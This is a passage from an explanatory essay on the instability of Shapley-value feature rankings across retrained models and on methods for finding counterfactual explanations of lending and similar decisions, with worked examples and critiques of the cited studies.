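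The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. But the theorem follows almost immediately from its premise. If two models order the features differently, no single order can match both, whatever the scores measure and whether or not the features are correlated. The disagreement between equally good models is the part that needs explaining.

Caraker and colleagues consider features that play exactly the same role. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training procedure is random and treats them the same way, either feature is equally likely to rank higher. Real features rarely meet this condition exactly, but similar ones can come close. The argument depends more on the features' equal roles than on their correlation. Two independent features with equal effects could also swap ranks from one training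 sample to the next. Correlation makes the problem worse because one feature can take over part of the other's score, so the gap between their scores can be large even when their order flips between models.

Their results for a breast cancer dataset fit this reading. A measure of tumour perimeter and one of tumour area had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48% across 50 retrained models, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature clearly mattered more than the other.

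Under the theorem, a faithful and total ranking of a single deployed model's features is still possible as long as the lender keeps that model, but the ranking may not hold after the next retraining.

### How large the gap can be

For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much one of two similar features can dominate the other. They assume that a feature's score is proportional to how many of the model's splits use it, and that the feature chosen first absorbs all the information it shares with the other. The second feature then has only a fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance left to contribute, where ρ is the correlation. With T trees, the first feature gets T ÷ (2 − ρ²) splits and the second gets (1 − ρ²)·T ÷ (2 − ρ²), so the ratio of their scores is

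1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the formula 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) gives a ratio of splits of 10.26, but in experiments with trees that split only once, the ratio was 2.16. The researchers explain that a single split divides a feature into "high" and "low" and so captures only about 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. They therefore change the formula to 1 ÷ (1 − αρ²), where α is the fraction captured. A value of α = 0.60 fit these trees best and gives a ratio of about 2.18 at the same correlation.

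The corrected formula does not work well for deeper trees. With a depth of 3, the ratio was only 1.32 at a correlation of 0.95. With a depth of 10, it was 2.23 at a correlation of just 0.3, where the original formula gives 1.10, and the researchers did not report a fitted α. The assumption that scores are proportional to splits was only roughly true, especially for deeper trees. The theorem does not depend on the formula, which gives a plausible reason why the gap grows with correlation but does not reliably predict its size.

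### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

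A dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, so a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances to qualify, and the unstable pair may consist of two features that hardly matter. The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair that is only slightly unstable. But they also calculate that a pair whose order flips in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, so a dataset with many such pairs is likely to produce at least one false alarm. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but not how much of a typical ranking is unreliable.

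The stability of a ranking also depends on what changes between training runs. When Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost, a boosting program, on all rows and columns of the same data, every seed produced the same ranking. In the breast cancer experiment, the data split changed along with the seed, and keeping the training data and test cases fixed cut the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. For neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. Sampling error in KernelSHAP explained little of this, since rerunning it on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

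Retraining can also change the main reason for refusing an applicant. In a simulation with 25 trained models and five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, the main reason depended on the model for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants. No unstable pairs were found in real data from LendingClub. Three pairs of features were correlated, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

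### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose to train many models, compute the mean absolute Shapley values for each, and average them. They call the method DASH. It leaves the deployed model and its predictions unchanged. The variance of the averaged scores falls in proportion to the number of models. If Δ is the true difference between two features' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models, getting the order right 95% of the time takes about

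2.71 · σ² ÷ Δ²

models. For tumour perimeter and area, Δ ÷ σ is about 0.15, so this would require about 120 models.

The researchers report in their summary that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, but several of their results are weaker. In a simulation, 25 models reduced it from 16–19% to 3–4%. For perimeter and area, it fell only from 45% to 30%. With 50 models it was zero, but they had trained only 50, so there was only one possible average. The zero is therefore probably weak evidence of what would happen with 50 new models.

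If two features are equally important, averaging their scores across models can only show that they are tied. Their averages will still differ slightly, so Caraker and colleagues treat features as tied when the difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error. Such a tie can mean that the features are interchangeable or that there are too few models to separate them. Scoring the features as a group also avoids an arbitrary order, and it does not require the individual features to be equally important.

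Besides requiring more training, averaging across retrained models makes the explanation less specific to the model that made the decision. Suppose the deployed model uses the loan amount and ignores the repayment, but the averaged ranking ties the two features. The tie describes what models of this kind tend to do, but it is wrong about the deployed model, and a refused applicant could expect that changing the repayment alone would affect the score.

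### Models that agree on the decision

The disagreeing models discussed so far were of the same type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares models of different types on 24 datasets. For each dataset and each of three random seeds, the study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression. It then compared the models' Shapley rankings for each test case that all five put in the same class. This produced 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models.

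The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In an analysis the study describes as covering 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8% had no top-three feature in common. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models classed as high-risk, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and the logistic regression to age.

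A linear model cannot represent interactions. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can give education a larger score for people with more experience, whereas in a linear model the score for education depends only on education.

But "equal predictions" here means only that the models assign a particular case to the same class. One model might estimate a risk of 51% and another 99%, so we would expect their attributions to differ. The logistic regression was also slightly less accurate, averaging 79% against about 82% for the others. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the explanation methods. When the study used LIME for all models, on five datasets, the gap in average rank correlation between the two kinds of pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The 76.8% figure also exaggerates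 the disagreement, since a swap between third and fourth place is enough to count.

Thackshanaramana considers another experiment the strongest evidence that the type of model is responsible. On identical data splits, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.37, while XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1. However, the study used default settings, under which XGBoost does not sample rows or columns, so the correlation of 1 probably comes from comparing a model with copies of itself, as in the runs where Caraker and colleagues turned sampling off. It does not show that different models of the same type agree. In a further comparison, 34% of pairs of neural networks had a rank correlation below 0.5, compared with 10% of pairs of tree-based models.

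As a practical check, the study also suggests explaining the same case with several models and averaging the rank correlations between their explanations. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same datasets used to test them, so they may work less well on other datasets.

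Some results show more agreement between models. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models of six types on each of two datasets, one on house prices and one on wine quality. They kept only the models whose error was within 15% of the best. Pairs of these models had different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons with SHAP, and in 3% or less with LIME.

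This result conflicts with the previous study less than it seems to. Only boosted models and, for the wine data, forests of trees were accurate enough to keep, so the researchers could not compare trees with linear models. The datasets also had only 8 and 11 features, and the researchers checked only which feature ranked first. Still, the result shows that choosing a different model from among the most accurate ones does not always change the top-ranked feature for a prediction.

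Spieker and colleagues also checked whether the disagreements reflected real differences between the models. If two models have different top features, each should respond more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. With SHAP, this did not hold in 76% of the disagreements for house prices and 66% for wine. Many of the disagreements may therefore come from the explanation method rather than from the models' behavior.

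## Finding a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation avoids many of the disagreements described so far because it does not divide a score among features. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running the model on the changed input. But there are usually many changes that would get a refused applicant approved, so a method needs a way to choose which to report.

### The objective

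Wachter and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem. Training a model means adjusting its weights to fit fixed data, whereas finding a counterfactual means keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input. For an original input x and a target output y′, they look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the output is close to the target, and d is the distance between x′ and the original input. In practice, a program solves for x′ with a fixed λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

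Suppose a score equals 2·x₁ + x₂ and must rise by 2.5, and d is the sum of the absolute changes. With λ = 0.1, the best answer is to change nothing. With λ = 1, x₁ rises by 1.125 and the score by 2.25. With λ = 10, the score rises by 2.475. As λ grows, the change in x₁ approaches 1.25, which raises the score by exactly 2.5.

### How distance decides which features change

If we measure the size of a change by its Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the smallest change that raises this score by 2.5 is (1, 0.5). It changes both features in proportion to their coefficients, because squaring makes one large change add more to the distance than two moderate ones. Its length is about 1.12, compared with 1.25 for changing x₁ alone. If we use the sum of absolute changes instead, the smallest change is (1.25, 0), which changes only the feature that raises the score most per unit. Its total is 1.25,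 compared with 1.5 for (1, 0.5). The explanation for the same model can therefore involve one feature or two, depending on how we measure distance.

The smallest change also depends on the features' units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the feature's values from their median. If the MAD is 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, one unit of this scaled distance adds 2 points along x₁ and 3 along x₂. The smallest change is then (0, 2.5), which changes only x₂ even though x₁ has the larger coefficient.

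For the lender's eight applicants, the MAD is 5 for income, 5 for loan amount and 100 for monthly repayment, so changing any feature by one unit of distance changes the score by 5 points. Applicant 1 needs 15 more points and could get them with an income of £45,000, a loan of £5,000 or a repayment of £100 a month. These three counterfactuals are equally close, so a search that starts from random values, as Wachter and colleagues' does, could return any of them or a mixture.

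Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. These are the results for one white student:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
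| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without an adjustment, the search changed grade averages far too much, here to an impossible 8.4, because they span a much smaller range than exam scores. The search also gave race meaningless values such as 0.3 or −1. To fix the race values, the researchers ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and kept the closer result.

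With that fix, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, while those for white students did not change race. A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depends on it. The prediction may still depend on race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because the search may have found a closer change.

### Search methods

Gradient descent starts from an input and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the objective. It is fast, but it needs a model with useful gradients, which rules out most models made of decision trees. It can also stop at an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points.

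With images, gradient descent tends to change many pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers look for such changes on purpose, and Wachter and colleagues note that, by one standard definition, an attack is a counterfactual. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) instead search the compressed codes from which a generative model produces images. In one example, a classifier had mistaken a handwritten 6 for a 0. After 1,000 steps, the search lengthened the stroke at the top left and raised the probability of a 6 from 0.15 to 0.70. However, encoding and rebuilding the image alone had already raised it to 0.27, so the visible edits do not account for the whole rise.

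*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduced Growing Spheres, an algorithm that requires only running the model. It samples random points in a small ball around the input. If the model gives any of them a different decision from the input's, the algorithm halves the radius until none gets a different decision. It then samples in successive shells farther out until a point gets a different decision, and keeps the closest such point. Finally, it restores features to their original values, starting with the one that changed least, for as long as the new decision holds.

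In the example 2·x₁ + x₂, the shells lead to a point near (1, 0.5). Restoring x₂ leaves a rise of only about 2, so the algorithm keeps both changes and misses the answer (1.25, 0), which changes only one feature. The last step undoes unnecessary changes, but it does not look for a different answer with fewer changes.

Integer programming can guarantee the best answer if the model is linear and its coefficients are known. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) give each feature a list of permitted changes, each with a penalty. A solver then finds the lowest-penalty combination that reverses the decision, or proves that there is none. In their experiments this took less than 0.1 seconds. The proof matters for recourse, a person's ability to get a better decision by changing things they can change, because an answer may still exist when gradient descent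 finds nothing.

If applicant 1's income is fixed and the lender offers only the loan amounts and repayments in the table, the solver would return the smaller loan with the smaller repayment, which scores 65. If the lender raised its threshold to 70, the solver would prove that applicant 1 has no recourse. Such proofs depend on the lists of allowed values. The solver will miss real options if the lists are too short, and may return unrealistic changes, such as a million-dollar income, if they are too generous.

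A fourth approach searches over sets of features and replaces their values with defaults. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think of this as removing evidence. For a suspicious card payment made abroad, for example, the program replaces the location with the cardholder's home country and checks whether the system would still flag the payment. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes Martens and Provost's version, which first tries each feature on its own. If no single replacement reverses the decision, the program takes the most promising set so far, tries adding each remaining feature to it, and repeats.

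If the defaults are the averages, replacing applicant 1's income gives a score of 55, and replacing either the loan amount or the repayment gives 50. The program therefore expands income first, and adding the loan amount gives 60, enough for approval. Replacing the loan amount and repayment together, which reversed the decision in the integer program, now gives only 55, too low for approval. The program may stop before checking every subset, so its answer is not always a minimal flipping set.

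| Search method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | a model with useful gradients |
| Growing Spheres | the model's decisions for any input |
| Integer programming | a linear model's coefficients, and lists of permitted changes with costs |
| Search over feature sets | the model's scores, and a default value for each feature |

Naming the features to change is also different from naming new values for them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The first names current values such that replacing them with any others would change the decision, and the second names new values that would change it. An income of £50,000 would get applicant 1 approved, so it is an explanation of the second kind. The current income of £30,000 is not one of the first kind, because raising it to £40,000 gives a score of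 55, which is too low for approval. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can find explanations of the first kind for every case. Nearly all existing methods provide the second kind, and their answers hold only if the rest of the input stays the same.

### Few changes, fixed features and several answers

The nearest counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. It may require too many changes to follow, or it may change the person's age. If it suggests only a higher income, it does not help someone who cannot earn more but could borrow less.

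DiCE, a program that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, addresses these problems by looking for k counterfactuals at once. It minimises

average loss + λ₁ · average distance from x − λ₂ · det(K)

The loss penalizes counterfactuals that don't reach the desired decision. It falls to zero once the model's probability for that decision is about 0.73, so making larger changes to push the probability to 1 doesn't reduce the loss further. K is a table of similarities, where the entry for two counterfactuals is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(K), measures diversity. For two counterfactuals it equals 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + distance)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3.

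Users can restrict features to a range or forbid changes to them. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features if the new decision still holds without them, much as Growing Spheres does. Ustun and colleagues' lists can also express one-way limits, for example that a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks trained on four datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all its answers were valid (they reversed the decision), even when the researchers asked for ten at a time. Methods without a diversity term returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. DiCE's answers were also further from the original input, because a varied set cannot consist only of the nearest points. In later tests by Mothilal and Tan, all its answers were valid on two credit datasets, but on hospital triage data the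 share fell to 68% in one of five settings. Work such as *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses DiCE as a standard point of comparison.

One of DiCE's explanations shows why the restrictions are necessary. The model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman earned no more than $50,000. In the counterfactual, it predicted more than $50,000 for a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. This is true of the model and could alert an auditor that it uses sex and marital status, but it is useless as advice to the woman.

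### Correlated features and plausible answers

Even when every feature in a counterfactual can change, the combination may be unrealistic. Two of applicant 1's nearest counterfactuals were a £5,000 loan repaid at £400 a month and a £20,000 loan repaid at £100 a month. The borrower would repay the first in about a year and the second in almost 17 years, even without interest. The lender may not offer loans on these terms, even though both would be approved under the formula.

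Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the score 2·x₁ + x₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The three changes below start from a case that is average in both features, and each raises the score by 2.5. The last column shows how common the resulting cases are (their density) relative to average cases.

| Change | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean distance | Relative density |
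|---|---|---|---|
| (1.25, 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 11% |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.12 | 54% |
| (0.85, 0.79) | 1.65 | 1.16 | 68% |

Each row is the best answer by one of the three measures. Changing x₁ alone gives the rarest combination, because it leaves x₂ at 0, while cases with x₁ = 1.25 have an average x₂ of 1. At a correlation of 0.99, an x₂ of 0 would be almost nine standard deviations below the average for such cases. If the model approves such an off-manifold input, the search may have found an error in the model.

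A plausibility term penalises rare combinations. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, train a neural network to estimate p(x′ | y′), the density of x′ among cases in the desired class, and add the penalty

max( δ − p(x′ | y′), 0 )

The penalty is zero once the density reaches the threshold δ. On a dataset of 178 wines, the penalty raised the share of counterfactuals that reached the threshold from 16% to 99%, while the average distance grew by about a fifth. The researchers set δ so that a quarter of the observed densities fell below it, so an "implausible" counterfactual may resemble a real but unusual case. The density estimate may also be wrong.

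*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) avoids invented combinations by using only real cases as counterfactuals. It connects two cases if the change from one to the other is small and feasible, and accepts a counterfactual only if a chain of such changes leads to it. This keeps the counterfactual realistic, but someone still has to specify which changes are feasible.

### One explanation for many people

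An auditor or a manager may want to know what would reverse the decisions for a whole group of people. A shared explanation's coverage is the fraction of the group whose decisions it would reverse, and its cost is how much the members would have to change.

The lender refused applicants 1 and 2, who need 15 and 5 more points. Raising both incomes by £15,000 would get both approved, but applicant 2 needs only £5,000 more. Raising both by £5,000 would get only applicant 2 approved. A shared target income of £45,000, instead of a shared increase, would be just enough for either of them, because their loans and repayments are the same. If applicants differ in other ways, a shared target can also be higher than some of them need.

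Fragkathoulas and colleagues limit the number of counterfactuals for the group, then either maximise coverage within a cost limit or minimise the highest individual cost for a required coverage. To look for unfairness, they compare the results for different groups, such as men and women. If one group needs more counterfactuals or higher costs for the same coverage, its members may find it harder to get the better decision.

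Wielopolski and colleagues' method divides cases into subgroups and finds one direction of change for each, while letting the size of the change vary from case to case. The subgroups and directions are optimised together by gradient descent, so the method requires a differentiable model, and it does not support categorical features. These are its results for a logistic regression on a dataset called Law, which has 2,220 cases and three features:

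| Explanation | Number of different changes | Average distance (sum of absolute changes) | Share plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change for everyone | 1 | 0.90 | 20% |
| One direction, individual sizes | 1 | 0.28 | 72% |
| Subgroups | 20.1 | 0.29 | 74% |
| Subgroups with plausibility term | 31.1 | 0.44 | 98% |
| Separate change for each case | 222 | 0.36 | 78% |

All the explanations reversed every decision. A single fixed change has to be large enough for the most difficult case, which explains its large distance. But the last row, for a separate search in each case, looks wrong. That search could have chosen the same changes as the shared search, so its best answers can't be further away on average. Its average distance was 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the shared search, which suggests that it did not find the nearest counterfactuals. The table therefore shows how well these programs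 performed, and is less reliable as a measure of how much distance sharing an explanation adds.

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Guéret and colleagues, 2023) tested whether shared targets help people understand a model. The idea came from dairy farmers, who wanted one explanation for several cows that a model predicted would fall ill. The algorithm takes five similar cases, finds a counterfactual for each with DiCE, and identifies the features that change most often. It then tries values of those features from real cases in the other class and keeps the values that reverse the most decisions.

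In the experiment, 207 people predicted whether a model would put someone's income above $50,000. They first judged 40 cases, seeing the correct answer and an explanation after each, then judged 40 new cases without help. On the new cases, accuracy was 81.6% for participants who had seen individual counterfactuals, 83.9% for those who had seen shared ones, and 83.2% for a third set of participants, who had also read that the person in the case belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

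The type of explanation had no significant overall effect (p = 0.84). Warren and colleagues still report "modest but definite improvements", based on a test for a rising trend across the three conditions (p = 0.013). This test is weak support because the third group's average accuracy was slightly lower than the second's. Participants were already right about 80% of the time in the first part, which left little room for a difference to appear.

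### Whether people prefer the nearest counterfactual

All of these methods use distance as a stand-in for effort. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people which counterfactuals they would rather act on. In a pilot study, 20 online participants each considered 20 refused loan applications, with two possible sets of changes for each. They chose the nearer set, measured by the sum of absolute changes scaled to each feature's range, in 63.81% of cases, and the set that changed fewer features in about 69%.

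The 63.81% figure comes from pairs the researchers had selected so that one option was nearer by the ordinary distance and the other was nearer by a distance with their own fixed weights for how hard each feature is to change. It therefore doesn't measure how often people prefer the nearest counterfactual in general. Participants chose the second option in only 36.29% of cases, so the researchers' guesses about difficulty matched people's choices less often than treating all features alike did. Participants also disagreed with one another. When they ranked the five features by how willing they were to change them, one put credit score next to loan amount, while another put the two at opposite ends.

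The second study used 25 choices from each of 41 participants to estimate personal weights, which measured how difficult each person found it to change each feature. In a later session, participants chose between the nearest counterfactual by the ordinary distance and one that was nearer by their own weights. They preferred the personal one 80.2% of the time. Whether the numbers were round made almost no difference.

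Many participants also rejected any change beyond a certain limit. One would not accept any option that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Choudhury and colleagues combined these limits with the personal weights in a model that discards unacceptable options and then picks the nearest remaining one. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, but these came from the study that inspired the model, so it may do worse with new people. The applications were also imaginary and had only five features, and the researchers recruited participants partly through student mailing lists and personal contacts.

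A lender can use the limits more easily than the weights, because an applicant can state the limits directly. Ustun and colleagues' solver could then exclude any change the applicant has ruled out and show whether an acceptable one remains.

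## Scores and counterfactuals for the same decision

A feature attribution and a counterfactual explanation can both be correct about a decision and still seem to contradict each other. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes-or-no features, such as a steady job (x₁), savings (x₂) and a guarantor (x₃), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is 4·x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant who has all three, (1, 1, 1), scores 6 and gets the loan. The baseline is (0, 0, 0).

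| Features changed to 0 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | approve |
| x₂ alone, or x₃ alone | 5 | approve |
| x₁ alone | 2 | refuse |
| x₂ and x₃ | 4 | refuse |
| x₁ and one other | 1 | refuse |
| all three | 0 | refuse |

Relative to the baseline, x₁ contributes 4 points, and x₂ and x₃ contribute 1 each. Changing both x₂ and x₃ reverses the approval, even though their low scores make them look unimportant and changing either one alone leaves the approval in place. Changing x₁ alone also reverses it, so the decision has two minimal flipping sets, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. The pair {x₁, x₂} also reverses the decision, but it is not minimal because it contains {x₁}.

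We could instead score each feature by how many minimal flipping sets contain it. Each feature belongs to one of the two sets, so all three tie. This corrects the impression that x₂ and x₃ don't matter, but x₁, which can reverse the decision by itself, looks no more important than x₂, which can do so only with x₃.

### Attributing the decision instead of the score

Part of the conflict arises because the contributions 4, 1 and 1 explain the score, while the flipping sets explain the decision. Shapley values can also explain the decision if we let v(S) be 1 when the lender would approve and 0 when it would refuse. As we add the features one by one, exactly one of them turns the refusal into an approval and gets the full credit of 1. Approval requires x₁ and at least one other feature, so x₁ gets the credit when it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. When x₁ comes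 first, the next feature gets the credit. The Shapley values of the decision are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

These values happen to be in the same proportion as the contributions to the score, 4, 1 and 1, but unlike the contributions, they depend on the threshold. If the lender approved scores of 4 or more, only x₁ would matter and the values would be 1, 0 and 0. With a threshold of 6, the applicant would need all three features, and each value would be 1/3.

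Fernández-Loría and colleagues built a model in which the difference is greater. Its score is A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃, the threshold is 1, and all three features change from 0 to 1. The Shapley values of the score are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ ranks first. Yet A₃ never affects the decision, because with or without it, the score is at least 1 if A₁ or A₂ is present and 0 otherwise.

Computing Shapley values for the decision fixes this, since A₃ then gets 0. However, two other models have identical Shapley values for the decision but different flipping sets.

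| Score (approve at 1 or more) | Shapley values of the decision | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
| A₁·A₂ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂} |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2·A₁·A₂ − A₁·A₃ − A₂·A₃ + 3·A₁·A₂·A₃ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂}, {A₃} |

In the last model, A₃ has a value of 0, but changing it alone reverses the decision. Adding A₃ turns a refusal into an approval in two orders and an approval into a refusal in two others, and these effects cancel.

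Few real models look like that one, but the difference between the other two also occurred in data from LendingClub. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default and simulated a lender that refused applicants with a predicted risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and income change. Each had a Shapley value of 0.5 for the decision, and changing either to its average was enough for approval. When they lowered the cutoff to 20.5%, the applicant needed both changes, but both Shapley values were still 0.5.

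Another of their cases is less clear. A charity's system decided which households to write to by multiplying each one's predicted probability of donating by its predicted donation. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicted the amount, yet it was part of all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write. That SHAP value describes only one of the two models, so it could differ from the feature's Shapley value for the decision itself.

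Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that a single number per feature cannot show how features work together in a decision. I think they are right, although a complete list of flipping sets can be hard to read. The applicant above had 15 such sets when all 12 features were allowed to change.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In the three-feature example, x₁ = 1 is necessary for the approval, in the sense that the lender would refuse this applicant without it. It is not sufficient, because an applicant with only x₁ scores 4. The values of x₁ and x₂ together are sufficient, because they guarantee a score of 5 whatever x₃ is. The values of x₁ and x₃ together are also sufficient.

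The minimal sufficient sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, differ from the minimal flipping sets, but every sufficient set must share a feature with every flipping set. Otherwise we could change the features in the flipping set without changing any in the sufficient set, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues define these ideas using actual causality, Joseph Halpern's theory of what caused a particular event. Here the event is the model's decision, and only the model's inputs are considered as causes. A feature's value is an actual cause if the decision depends on it under some setting of the other features. It is a "but-for" cause if changing it reverses the decision while the other features keep their current values. Their example is the rule above with every number divided by ten. For this applicant, x₁ is the only single feature that is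 a but-for cause. All three features are actual causes, though, because changing x₂ reverses the decision once x₃ is set to 0, and changing x₃ reverses it once x₂ is set to 0.

Since values are rarely necessary or sufficient in every case, the researchers measure both by degree:

- Necessity: among cases with this value and this decision, how often does changing only the value reverse the decision?
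- Sufficiency: if we fix the value and vary all other features, how often is the decision the same?

The following results hold if all eight combinations of the three features are equally likely and "changing" a value means setting it to 0.

| Values | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| x₂ = 1 (or x₃ = 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

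According to Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, counterfactual methods search for feature values that are necessary for a decision, while LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring whether a value is sufficient. Shapley values fit this description only loosely, because they measure how much a feature adds to the model's output, not how often the decision stays the same when other features change.

### Testing the top-ranked features

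Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether highly ranked features are necessary or sufficient in practice, using data on incomes (Adult), LendingClub loans and German credit. They ranked the features of 200 test cases with LIME and SHAP, then searched for counterfactuals with DiCE and with Wachter and colleagues' method. To test necessity, they let only one top feature change, requested between one and eight different counterfactuals, and recorded the share of those that the search found. To test sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let the others change, and recorded how far the share fell compared with a search that could change every feature.

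If we ask for one counterfactual in the three-feature example, these measures give necessities of 1, 0 and 0. All three sufficiencies are 0, because fixing any single feature still leaves a way to reverse the decision.

On the German credit data, which has 20 features, the necessity of each of the top three features was at most 50% and often below 30%. Altering features outside the top three changed the decision in almost 100% of attempts. Sufficiency was near zero for the German credit and income data, and below 20% for LendingClub with DiCE. Higher-ranked features still usually had higher necessity.

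The comparison is somewhat biased against the top features, since it tests one feature against 17 others. The measure also depends on how many values a feature can take. In the LendingClub data, the most important feature was usually a loan grade with seven levels. Changing only the grade could almost always produce one counterfactual, but it could never produce eight different ones, because there are only six other grades to try. This limit explains part of the fall in necessity as the researchers asked for more counterfactuals. Still, the low sufficiency scores show that a decision can often change even if its top-ranked feature does not.

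For a neural network that predicted hospital admission from 222 features, changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about 26% of cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity level that the triage nurse assigned.

### Scores from counting changes

The same study also turned counterfactuals into attributions, scoring each feature by the share of an applicant's counterfactuals in which it changes. For the income and LendingClub data, which had only eight features, these scores could agree well with LIME and SHAP. For German credit, the correlation between the DiCE scores and either LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25 and sometimes negative. DiCE's top two features in 98% of cases were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

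Such a uniform result may reflect the search as much as the model. DiCE looks for varied counterfactuals, so it may change features that a search for the nearest one would leave alone. On the same data, scores from Wachter and colleagues' method agreed less with scores from DiCE than with those from LIME and SHAP.

In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) extend the counts from single cases to regions of similar cases and to whole datasets. They also let the user ignore small changes, such as those below 10% of a feature's range. On a loan dataset, they used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 200 refused applicants. The credit score changed in 76% of the counterfactuals, the length of the loan in 20% and the loan amount in 16%. SHAP had the same top three features but ranked income fourth, while FLEX ranked it seventh.

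In a dataset of road accidents in Addis Ababa, the scores for a region of experienced drivers had a correlation of only 0.35 with those for the whole dataset. This is a reason to look at regions separately, but each region contained just five accidents, so chance may explain much of the difference.

Keshtmand and colleagues say that FLEX needs much less computation than KernelSHAP, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of features. But their calculation leaves out the work of finding the counterfactuals, and TreeSHAP would avoid the exponential growth for the random forests they used. FLEX also doesn't record which features change together. If a loan amount and a repayment each change in half of the counterfactuals, a reader can't tell from the counts whether they change together or are alternatives.

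### Counterfactuals as the baseline

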